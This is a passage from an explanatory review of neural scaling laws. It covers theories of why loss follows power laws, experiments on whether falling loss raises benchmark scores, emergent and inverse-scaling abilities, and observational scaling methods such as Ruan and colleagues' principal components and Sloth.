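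The quantization model makes a firmer prediction about data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to acquire a quantum, the exponent for data should be α/(α+1), where α is the exponent for parameters, so it should always be the smaller of the two. The refitted Chinchilla exponent for parameters is 0.35, which predicts 0.26 for data, but the fit gives 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar failure for training steps, where the quantization model usually predicts too small an exponent. It offers an alternative in which skills depend on one another and are learned in sequence, like falling dominoes. This makes the exponents for parameters and training steps equal, but the paper does not claim that this fully describes scaling either. Dependence between skills is a natural addition, since long division, for example, is hard to learn before subtraction.

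The best evidence for sudden learning in real language models comes from *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They trained models of up to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs and tracked the loss on individual tokens. A typical token's loss stayed flat, dropped over a fairly short interval, then levelled off again. The drop came at about the same point when they repeated a run with a different random seed. Many tokens' losses dropped early, and fewer and fewer dropped later. From this spread of learning times, they could reconstruct the smooth average loss curve, whether they varied training steps, data or model size. This supports the idea that the smooth average is made up of many separate steps. But those steps may not correspond to skills, because a model may learn to predict one token in one context without gaining an ability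 that anyone would name.

### Power laws from random walks

Both accounts attribute the power law to a property of the data, either their dimension or how often they call for each skill. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested whether the data need to contain a power law at all. They made a random network of 8,192 points joined by about 53,000 links, and generated sequences by stepping from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Over a long walk, every possible step is equally common, so the sequences don't have a few frequent patterns and a long tail of rare ones.

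Small transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with average exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fit worse, with about 7 times the squared error for parameters and 24 times for data. Barkeshli and colleagues note that sequences of discrete tokens have no obvious manifold, so the account based on dimension does not seem to apply. They do not rule out that power laws develop inside the networks during training.

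A power law in the loss is therefore poor evidence for any one mechanism. The skills account may still be right about language, where word frequencies follow a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the exponent depends heavily on the details of the data. With the same training settings, the exponent for parameters fell from 0.98 on text generated from the frequencies of word pairs to 0.50 on real text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted exponents for data from two measurements of a text collection: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much uncertainty about the next token falls as context is added. With no adjustable constants, the predictions closely matched training experiments on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. This is a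 much stricter test than fitting a curve afterwards, although it covers only two datasets and only the case where data are the limiting factor.

Barkeshli and colleagues also criticized the Chinchilla formula for lacking a theoretical basis and fitting its own data poorly. When they reanalysed the recovered Chinchilla runs, fitting a separate curve to each model size cut the squared error to about a sixth. Extra constants always improve a fit, so runs held back from the fitting give a fairer comparison. On those runs, a small neural network trained to predict the loss had about half the formula's error. The formula assumes a single exponent for data, but the separate curves had exponents from about 0.3 to 0.6. Their method still supports the practical advice to grow parameters and data at nearly the same rate.

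They also warn that small models could often represent a better solution than the one training finds. If researchers found the best possible training method for each size separately, the power law in parameters might in principle disappear. This warning matters more for treating size as a lever, because part of the apparent effect of size may come from training methods that work better on large networks.

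### From lower loss to combinations of skills

Useful tasks usually require several skills at once. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that as loss falls, models become competent at combinations of skills as well as at single skills. They assume the scaling laws and do not try to explain how training works.

A sentence made famous by the computer scientist Terry Winograd illustrates how Arora and Goyal link loss to understanding: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." People know at once that "they" means the councilmen. A model that gives each reading a probability of one half has an avoidable loss of about 0.69 on the question of who feared violence. Such mistakes contribute to the small part of the total loss that scale can reduce. Arora and Goyal assume that suitable multiple-choice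 questions about each text would have an average loss close to this reducible part.

They also assume that each text needs *k* skills drawn at random from a very large set. This does most of the work. Because every text mixes skills at random, a model's mistakes cannot all fall on a few skills. Let θ be the share of texts with mistakes, and let *b* be the share of all the skill uses in those texts that belong to the worst-affected fraction *a* of skills. The theorem rules out any value of *b* above *a* for which

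kθ·[b·log(b/a) + (1 − b)·log((1 − b)/(1 − a))] > −θ·log θ − (1 − θ)·log(1 − θ).

For example, if a model makes mistakes on a tenth of texts and each text needs eight skills, the worst-affected fifth of skills can account for at most about 61% of the skill uses in the texts with mistakes. So for at least 80% of skills, the model makes mistakes on no more than about 31% of the texts that need them. With sixteen skills per text, this limit falls to about 24%.

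By the same reasoning, when the avoidable loss halves, the guarantee for pairs of skills becomes as good as the guarantee for single skills was before. Increasing parameters and data tenfold each roughly halves the avoidable loss. Three such increases, which multiply compute by a million, therefore extend the guarantee to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10³² such groups, far more than any training text could contain, so the model must be competent at combinations it has never seen.

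Arora and Goyal illustrated the idea by asking a chatbot to write a few lines that used several named skills, and left thorough testing for later. Random mixing is an idealization, because certain skills occur together in real text. Their theory allows for separate collections of text, such as mathematics, news and code, but cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each. The guarantee covers only text like the training data, which is a serious limit for research on problems that nobody has written about.

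### Rare and absent skills

On the skills account, scaling improves a broad range of abilities because larger models learn more of a long list of skills, which includes most of what people test. A skill's place on the list depends on how much it helps predict the training text, regardless of its value for other purposes. Rare skills come late, and skills that never help with prediction are not on the list. More passes over the same text do little to extend what a model learns because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, repetition adds no new rare skills. Arora and Goyal's guarantee has a similar gap because its general form weights skills by how often text needs them, so the unprotected fifth in the example above could include a very large number of rare ones.

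Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, tested the prediction about rare skills. They trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and mixed in entirely new tasks at chosen frequencies. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. Simpler experiments suggested why. A small network briefly learned a rare task when examples appeared, then lost it as updates for common tasks overwrote the same parameters. A larger network had already learned the common tasks well enough that those updates were weak, so it remembered the rare task until the next examples came.

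In those simpler experiments, the small networks had enough capacity to learn any one of the tasks alone but failed because the tasks were mixed. Changing the mixture can therefore provide some of the benefit of adding parameters. Wang and colleagues reduced loss 11% faster by giving more weight to texts whose tokens a model was ready to learn. For a skill that is rare in ordinary text, choosing the training data may bring improvement with fewer resources than scaling up.

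Michaud and colleagues suggested that developers could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it helps with prediction. Huang and colleagues could set this frequency because they had invented the tasks. This frequency is much harder to estimate for a skill such as designing an experiment, partly because the quanta researchers extract from trained models often do not correspond to skills people can interpret (*What do Language Models Learn and When?*, 2026).

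## Experiments on whether lower loss raises task scores

A lower loss on the correct answer to a question makes a model more likely to give that answer. But pretraining loss is an average over a huge collection of documents, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why this average can differ from the loss on a test answer. Some documents are much easier to predict than others, and a test question may resemble nothing in the training text. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether task scores follow the average loss, and several teams have run them by training a series of models with one recipe and recording both.

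### Forecasting a score in two steps

Most of these teams fit a formula that predicts loss from parameters and data, then fit a second curve that converts loss into a task score. They combine the two to forecast a model's score before training it. The second curve is often S-shaped because scores level off near chance at high loss and near perfect at very low loss.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. Their second step was

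Err = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where Err is the share of questions a model gets wrong, L is its loss on unseen web text, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Using a twentieth of the compute, they forecast the largest model's average error rate on 17 tasks. For one text collection the forecast was off by only 0.05% of the true value, and for the other two by 0.14% and 2.94%. The method also worked for a small model trained far past the usual 20 tokens per parameter. With 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, its average error rate came out within 3.6% of the forecast.

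Forecasts for single tasks were much worse, since averaging cancels many of the errors. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the predicted error rate was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. The best result also depended on including one mid-sized model in the fit, without which the error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The 17 tasks were chosen from a list of 46 because models with about 154 million parameters could already beat chance on them by ten points.

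Before training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta used the two-step method to forecast the model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta first related compute to the loss on correct answers, using training runs of at most 10²² operations. It then related that loss to accuracy, using the same runs and the older Llama 2 models. The forecast was only slightly too low, although the final run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small runs. However, this was only one benchmark, and the Llama 2 models supplied data for a part of the curve relating loss to accuracy that the small runs could not reach.

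In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) at the Allen Institute for AI tried to forecast scores on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two larger models. On four of eight tasks, including the MMLU exam questions, the forecasts for both models were within two percentage points of the true scores. The average error over all eight tasks was about four points, and on ARC Challenge the forecasts were off by about 17% of the true score. Forecasts tended to be worse on tasks where a small model's score varied most near the end of training, so part of the error probably comes from noisy tests.

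### Equal loss and equal scores

Du and colleagues tested whether a model's size affects its task scores once its loss is known. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saving a copy about every 43 billion tokens and testing it on 12 English and Chinese datasets. At the same loss, the three sizes had the same scores. Another 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch for a chosen length, mostly fell on the same curves of score against loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a similar pattern even when the network's design varies at random, although the curve for a given task can be uneven and sometimes changes direction.

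This result supports treating scale as a single lever. If a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly reach the same loss and can do the same things, it matters less which input a developer raises. The result doesn't show that loss itself causes ability, because the experimenters changed model size and training length, and loss and scores changed together. It also holds only when the training text and the way it is split into tokens stay the same, since losses are not comparable otherwise.

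On eight of the 12 datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (a set of math word problems). The 28 smaller models, none of which was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

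Such thresholds were already controversial. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) had collected dozens of "emergent" abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla did better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested a different kind of network, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

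Examples like these suggest that more scale can bring abilities that nobody specifically trained for, and that a developer, or an AI system planning its successor, can't always tell from small models which abilities the next increase in scale will bring.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score answers. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right independently with probability p, a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer will give an average score of p¹⁰.

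| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of tokens right | Share of answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. An observer who saw only the last column would think the ability had appeared at around 80%. According to Quanta Magazine, when the three researchers rescored addition problems by how much of the digit sequence was correct, the jump became a gradual rise.

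Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection about all-or-nothing scoring. On six of the tasks where scores jumped suddenly, the loss on the correct answers fell among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought the scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right.

A sharp rise can still be predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models at Apple, with up to 17 billion parameters, and skipped the intermediate loss. They found that a simple formula fitted 12 benchmarks well:

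−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy after a correction for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They offer no explanation for the formula, but the arithmetic in the table suggests one. For a ten-token answer, −ln Q is ten times the loss per token, so the formula follows if that loss falls towards zero as a power of compute.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with more than four for two versions of the two-step method. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy in a single step, the error was more than 30 points, but they used a different formula and forecast much further ahead, to models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest model in the ladder. Krajewski and colleagues'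 result is therefore encouraging over a short range. It is also little help in predicting when a new ability will appear, because they left runs that scored less than five points above chance out of the fit.

A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose more training raises a model's probability for the right option from 2% to 4%, and for a tempting wrong option from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the right answer falls by ln 2, or about 0.69, but its choice changes from right to wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five families of models. For about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75. When they divided the right answer's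 probability by the total for all the options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy correlated with compute even less. Scale can therefore affect what a model learns more consistently than its test scores suggest.

Smoother scoring does not remove every threshold. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability a model assigned to the right answer, and this too stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier but was still no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives four options equal probability.

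The format of the questions also matters. The ladder experiments took the answer to which a model assigned the highest probability as text, and models with at most 1.3 billion parameters were enough to forecast MMLU scores. Bhagia and colleagues note that models cannot read a list of options and reply with a letter until they have several billion parameters. Some of the sudden rise on MMLU may therefore come from models learning to answer in this format. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues tested their models on reading-comprehension questions in a similar format, and those scores rose from the start. They suspect that the scores followed different patterns because the questions differed in difficulty.

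Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the way tasks are scored explains some reported jumps but not others. Researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples, and inside networks during training.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the random seed can also affect when an ability appears, and whether it appears at all, in training runs of the same size. It links some abilities to a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Intervening on a small set of these heads could bring out an ability before it arose naturally. If so, a larger model may be more likely, but not certain, to acquire an ability, and the average score over many runs would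 rise gradually even if the score in each run jumps. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Irregular scaling on many tasks

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the claim that scale improves almost everything. It re-examined all 46 tasks, including those that Gadre and colleagues had set aside, and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores worsened, changed direction, jumped, followed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

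Scale helps with more than 39% of the tasks, because sudden jumps and noisy rises count as irregular here but are still improvements. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and some of the curves are probably flat because the tests were too hard for all of them. A narrow range of losses can also mislead. In an example from Lourie and colleagues, one series of models showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while another series that covered a wider range of losses showed a much clearer one.

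Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose steadily in one team's models, while in another team's the curve changed direction. The two teams had used some of the same training text, but their models differed in design and their versions of the test had different numbers of answer choices. If such details can change the shape of the curve, a trend on one version of a benchmark is weak evidence about the underlying ability.

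The relationship between loss and task scores also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner as loss fell when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. A claim that one model has lower loss is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the text, and it can mislead when the models' training data differ. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes part of the problem to averaging the loss over tokens, and proposes predicting scores from the losses on individual tokens.

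### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models do worse on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, that offered money for examples of such tasks. The organizers tested 99 submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, and awarded 11 prizes. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the tasks were not trick questions for them.

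McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

- **Strong expectations from training.** Asked to copy a sentence that contained a misspelling, larger models were more likely to correct it. They also did worse when a prompt redefined π as 462 and asked a question that depended on the new value.
- **Imitation of human errors.** Larger models were worse at inferring that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false", which is a step that people often get wrong in writing.
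- **An easier task inside the real one.** When the contestants added "not" to ordinary questions, larger models tended to answer the original question.
- **Misleading examples.** One prompt described several bets in which the sensible choice had also paid off. The last bet was sensible but lost, or foolish but won, and larger models judged it by the outcome.

The first of these is the most serious problem for the idea of a single lever, because the failure has the same cause as the lower loss. A model that has learned more about how sentences usually continue gives the usual continuation a higher probability, which makes it more likely to be wrong when the prompt calls for something unusual.

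More scale reversed many of the trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the 11 tasks on PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters and five times the compute of the largest models in the contest. Scores fell and then recovered on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and still got worse on four. The paper's explanation is that only a sufficiently large model can ignore the easier task and do the real one. Scores can also rise with scale and then fall, as they did on a prize-winning task in which models had to obey an initial instruction to ignore any later ones.

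The contest shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are, because the entrants were looking for them. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) gives a rough idea of their frequency in ordinary tests. On 115 of 1,485 problems from five benchmarks (7.7%), models with at most 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion, by 66% to 42% on average. Selection explains part of this gap, since the problems were chosen because the smaller models did better on them, and a few would show that result by chance. As the title indicates, making models answer briefly changes the ranking, so the length of the larger models' answers may partly explain their lower scores.

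Average performance can improve smoothly with scale even when performance on some problems temporarily gets worse. Krajewski and colleagues point out that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, even though larger models did worse on some of the problems before still larger ones did better.

### How far "almost everything improves" holds

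When the recipe and training text are fixed, the experiments support a fairly strong version of the claim that lower loss raises task scores. Average scores rise as loss falls, and so do scores on most individual standard benchmarks once models are large enough to do better than chance. Clear declines occur in a minority of cases and often reverse. It would be too strong to say that small increases in compute improve almost everything, because many abilities stay at chance while compute grows tenfold or even a hundredfold.

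Whether scaling improves a given ability also depends on the training data. Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiment using only C4, a collection of general web text, in place of their mixture of web text, code and mathematics. The budgets again went up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. Scores on eight of the 12 benchmarks still rose to more than ten points above chance, but the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. Testing only reading and general knowledge would therefore have suggested a broad improvement. Improving at code or mathematics would have required changing the data as well as the scale.

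There is least evidence about the abilities that Good's argument depends on most. Nearly all of these tests consist of short questions with known answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier work on predicting scores had not covered hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming. Most of the models in these studies also had no training after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such training can change scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. None of the controlled experiments measured how falling loss affects other abilities that research requires, such as choosing problems, designing experiments and noticing mistakes over days or weeks.

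## Benchmark scores of published models predicted from training compute

Few researchers can afford to train a long series of language models, so controlled experiments cover only a handful of training recipes, mostly at small sizes. Developers have released hundreds of models that anyone can test, some of them far larger. Comparing these models is less reliable because no experimenter chose how much compute each one received. Models within one family, such as Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, are easier to compare because they share most of a training recipe. But a family usually has only three to five sizes, too few to establish a reliable trend.

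*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) proposed a way to study scaling across many model families at once. It suggests that all language models draw on the same few underlying abilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those abilities. If so, adding compute has much the same broad effect whoever trains the model, and improving the training method has an effect similar to adding compute.

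### Three components from eight benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models, meaning models with no training after pretraining, from 21 families. The models ranged from 70 million to 180 billion parameters. Some families were trained mainly on code, and one, Microsoft's Phi, was trained partly on text written by other models.

The eight benchmarks were MMLU, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K, HumanEval (short programming problems), TruthfulQA (truthfulness), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and XWinograd (a similar test in several languages). Most scores came from a public leaderboard, and Ruan and colleagues ran the missing tests themselves where they could, which left less than 1% of the table blank. They filled each gap with the benchmark's average, found the main pattern in the completed table, replaced each guess with the value that this pattern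 implied, and repeated the last two steps until the guesses settled.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then another that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the table, and the first three for about 97%. The first is close to a weighted average of all eight scores, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming. Factor analyses that don't use compute find a similar pattern.

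Three equations relate these components to compute and to new tasks. *C* is a model's training compute, and *S* is its scores on the three components.

- **Known benchmarks:** score on benchmark *i* ≈ γᵢ·S, after subtracting the benchmark's average. The three weights in γᵢ are the same for every model.
- **Compute:** S ≈ θ·log C + ν. The slopes θ and starting levels ν belong to a family, so each family has three of each.
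- **A new task:** Y ≈ σ(β·S + α), where Y is accuracy and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The weights β and the constant α belong to the task, and all families share them.

The middle equation contains the claim about compute. Ruan and colleagues estimated *C* as 6ND wherever developers had published the numbers of parameters (N) and tokens (D). Within each family they plotted, the general component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation (R² > 0.9). The other two components followed straight lines less closely.

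An R² that high is less impressive when it comes from fitting a line with two free constants to three or four points that all rise. In several families, also, only model size varied. All three Llama 2 models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, and all eight Pythia models on 0.3 trillion. Compute is proportional to parameters within such a family, so the fit can't separate the effect of more compute from that of more parameters alone.

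### Converting one family's compute into another's

The equations give a way to compare families. For a given task, β·S + α should rise within a family as w·log C + b, where w and b are two constants fitted to that family. Ruan and colleagues took Llama 2 as the reference and asked how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match some other model on the task:

log C̄ = (β·S + α − b)/w.

Here C̄ is the Llama 2 equivalent of the other model's compute, and b and w are Llama 2's constants.

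Ruan and colleagues published fitted weights for predicting accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, when the prompt tells the model to reason step by step. The weights apply to scores on the original benchmarks, excluding GSM8K itself. For BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters trained with about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, they give β·S + α = −2.32, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 9%. For Llama 2 on this task, w = 2.04 and b = −5.53, with compute in units of 10²¹ operations, so log₁₀ C̄ = (−2.32 + 5.53)/2.04 ≈ 1.57 and C̄ is about 37 units. A Llama 2 model should therefore match BLOOM on GSM8K with about a tenth of the compute.

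The same calculation for other models gives the following equivalents, in units of 10²¹ operations. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, used here without step-by-step prompting.

| Model | Own compute | Llama 2 equivalent on GSM8K | Llama 2 equivalent on BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 840 | 820 (1.0×) | 840 (1.0×) |
| BLOOM 176B | 387 | 37 (0.1×) | 49 (0.1×) |
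| Qwen1.5 7B | 168 | 540 (3.2×) | 560 (3.3×) |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1,296 | 2,500 (1.9×) | 2,700 (2.1×) |
| Code Llama 34B | 514 | 390 (0.8×) | 1,100 (2.1×) |
| Phi-2 | 23 | 1,300 (56×) | 1,100 (50×) |

The estimate for Llama 2 70B equals its actual training compute, as it should. The other rows show that efficiency within a family can vary with model size and task. Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a smaller advantage at 72 billion parameters than at 7 billion, because each family's equation has its own slope as well as its own starting level. Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on code, looks slightly inefficient on one task and twice as efficient on the other.

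Phi-2's fiftyfold advantage needs more caution because, as Ruan and colleagues point out, its compute figure omits the compute other models used to write its training text. The GSM8K formula also gives XWinograd a negative weight, so Phi-2's poor score on that multilingual test raises its equivalent compute. If Phi-2 had Llama 2 70B's XWinograd score, its equivalent compute would fall from about 1,300 units to about 570. Weights like these can predict well without measuring what each skill contributes.

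### Predictions for stronger models

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models with no more compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations) and predicted the scores of the other 30. They began with tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of supposedly sudden abilities, including unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute cutoff to a quarter of its original value and dropped GSM8K from the inputs, because the prediction would otherwise have been too easy.

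With this many models, scores on the four tasks followed smooth S-shaped curves, and scores from models barely above chance were often enough to predict where the steep part would come. The earlier studies had perhaps five models across several orders of magnitude of compute, so a steep but continuous rise could easily look like a jump. One forecast, for a task of writing words in the phonetic alphabet, got the general rise right but the shape of the curve wrong.

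Ruan and colleagues also tested a harder case, agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row. They used two collections of these tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and models with further training to follow instructions. They held out the top 10% of models on each collection: GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Formulas fitted to the weaker models predicted the held-out scores accurately, although the forecasts were somewhat low when they held out a fifth of the models. HumanEval had a large weight in both formulas, which suggests that programming skill matters a lot for agents. On the fitted AgentBench curve, ten times the equivalent compute would raise a score of 10% to about 23%.

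They also predicted how much models gain from two prompting methods on GSM8K. One shows the model eight worked examples so that it reasons step by step. The other samples five such chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. The published curves imply these accuracies:

| Llama 2 equivalent compute | Direct answer | Step by step | Step by step with voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10²¹ | 2% | 3% | 2% |
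| 8.4 × 10²² (Llama 2 7B) | 6% | 17% | 18% |
| 8.4 × 10²³ (Llama 2 70B) | 17% | 61% | 66% |

A method that requires no training barely helps the smallest model but more than triples the largest model's score. Because the method's benefit depends on scale, it is hard to say how much of the 61% is due to scale and how much to the method.

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them four months later on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. This guarded against adjusting the method until it fit the models they already had. The forecasts for the sudden abilities matched the results well. Those for GSM8K with direct answers were less accurate but followed the general trend. The approach also requires testing few models, since 12 well-chosen ones reproduced the prompting curves almost as well as all 47.

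All of these successful predictions of a large model's score on a new task used that model's scores on familiar benchmarks as input, rather than its training compute. When Ruan and colleagues predicted from compute alone, across model families, the errors on the abilities that appear suddenly were much larger. They could not do this for GPT-4 and Claude 2 because the developers had not disclosed the compute. The tests are therefore good evidence that models' scores on different tasks, including agent tasks, are correlated, but they provide much less evidence that more compute raises those scores.

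### What else varied with compute

The within-family lines are the better evidence on compute, since models in a family share most of their data and methods, though not all. In the original Llama family, the two smaller models were trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. Ruan and colleagues also acknowledge that efficiency may vary within a family.

Nearly everything varies between model families, and differences in training text can give models with almost equal compute different strengths. StarCoderBase, a model trained mainly on code, used 9.3 × 10²² operations, about a tenth more than Llama 2 7B. It solved 34% of HumanEval's programming problems, compared with 13% for Llama 2 7B, but scored 47% on HellaSwag's questions about everyday scenes, compared with 78%.

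Later models tend to have both more compute and better training recipes, so a trend across model families attributes some of the benefit of better recipes to compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tried to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer in a regression on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Company-specific effects explained 14% to 18% of the differences in performance, and among smaller models some developers were up to 61 times as efficient with compute as others. The growth in compute still had a larger effect than these advantages. But the regression only adjusts for differences that its terms capture. If a company improves its data in the same year that it enlarges its models, the regression may attribute the gain from better data to compute.

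The range of models is narrow too. Nearly all of the original 77 are dense transformers without post-training, and the method assumes that no benchmark questions leaked into the training text. Such leaks can greatly inflate scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* describes a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. Nobody has established why, but a score raised without the underlying ability would look like this.

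### Sloth: parameters and data as separate inputs

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, replaced total compute with separate terms for parameters and data. They also objected that Ruan and colleagues' method is too flexible, since a family with few models can't support its own slope as well as its own starting level, and that it can only predict a new score for a model that already exists. Their formula for each underlying skill is

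skill = a + b₁·log N + b₂·log D + b₃·log N·log D,

where N is parameters and D is training tokens. The constant *a* measures how efficient a family is at that skill and absorbs differences in data quality and later training. The slopes b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the same for every family. This is a stricter version of the claim that families differ only in efficiency.

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the Sloth formula to 30 model families and 12 benchmarks. In their main test, they gave the method only the smallest model of a held-out family and predicted the scores of the larger ones. This is closer to a forecast from scale than any of Ruan and colleagues' tests, because the larger models need not exist yet. Sloth's errors were often lower than those of formulas based on total compute. Assuming a few shared skills, instead of fitting every benchmark separately, did not make the predictions worse.

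The fit with three skills worked best, and the skills responded differently to the two inputs:

- **Reasoning**, which includes mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles, depended mostly on the number of parameters and only slightly on tokens.
- **Knowledge**, which includes common sense and school science, rose strongly with both.
- **Instruction following** also rose with both, but training on examples of instructions raised it much more than the differences in size or data did. The same training brought no consistent gain in the other two skills.

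If this is right, developers have at least two levers with overlapping effects, and the best way to divide compute depends on which skill they want. Sloth's recommended model for instruction following with 10²¹ operations has 160 million parameters and is trained on about a trillion tokens. That is 6,500 tokens per parameter, whereas the lowest pretraining loss comes at about 20.

The evidence for these separate effects is weaker than a sample of 30 families suggests. Each family has its own constant, so the estimated effect of data comes mostly from families whose members trained on different amounts of text, and many families hold that amount fixed. The skills also vary with the number of skills assumed. With two instead of three, instruction following merges into the others, and with four, its dependence on size and data changes. The finding that reasoning depends mainly on size held in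 both cases.

### The search for causal order among abilities

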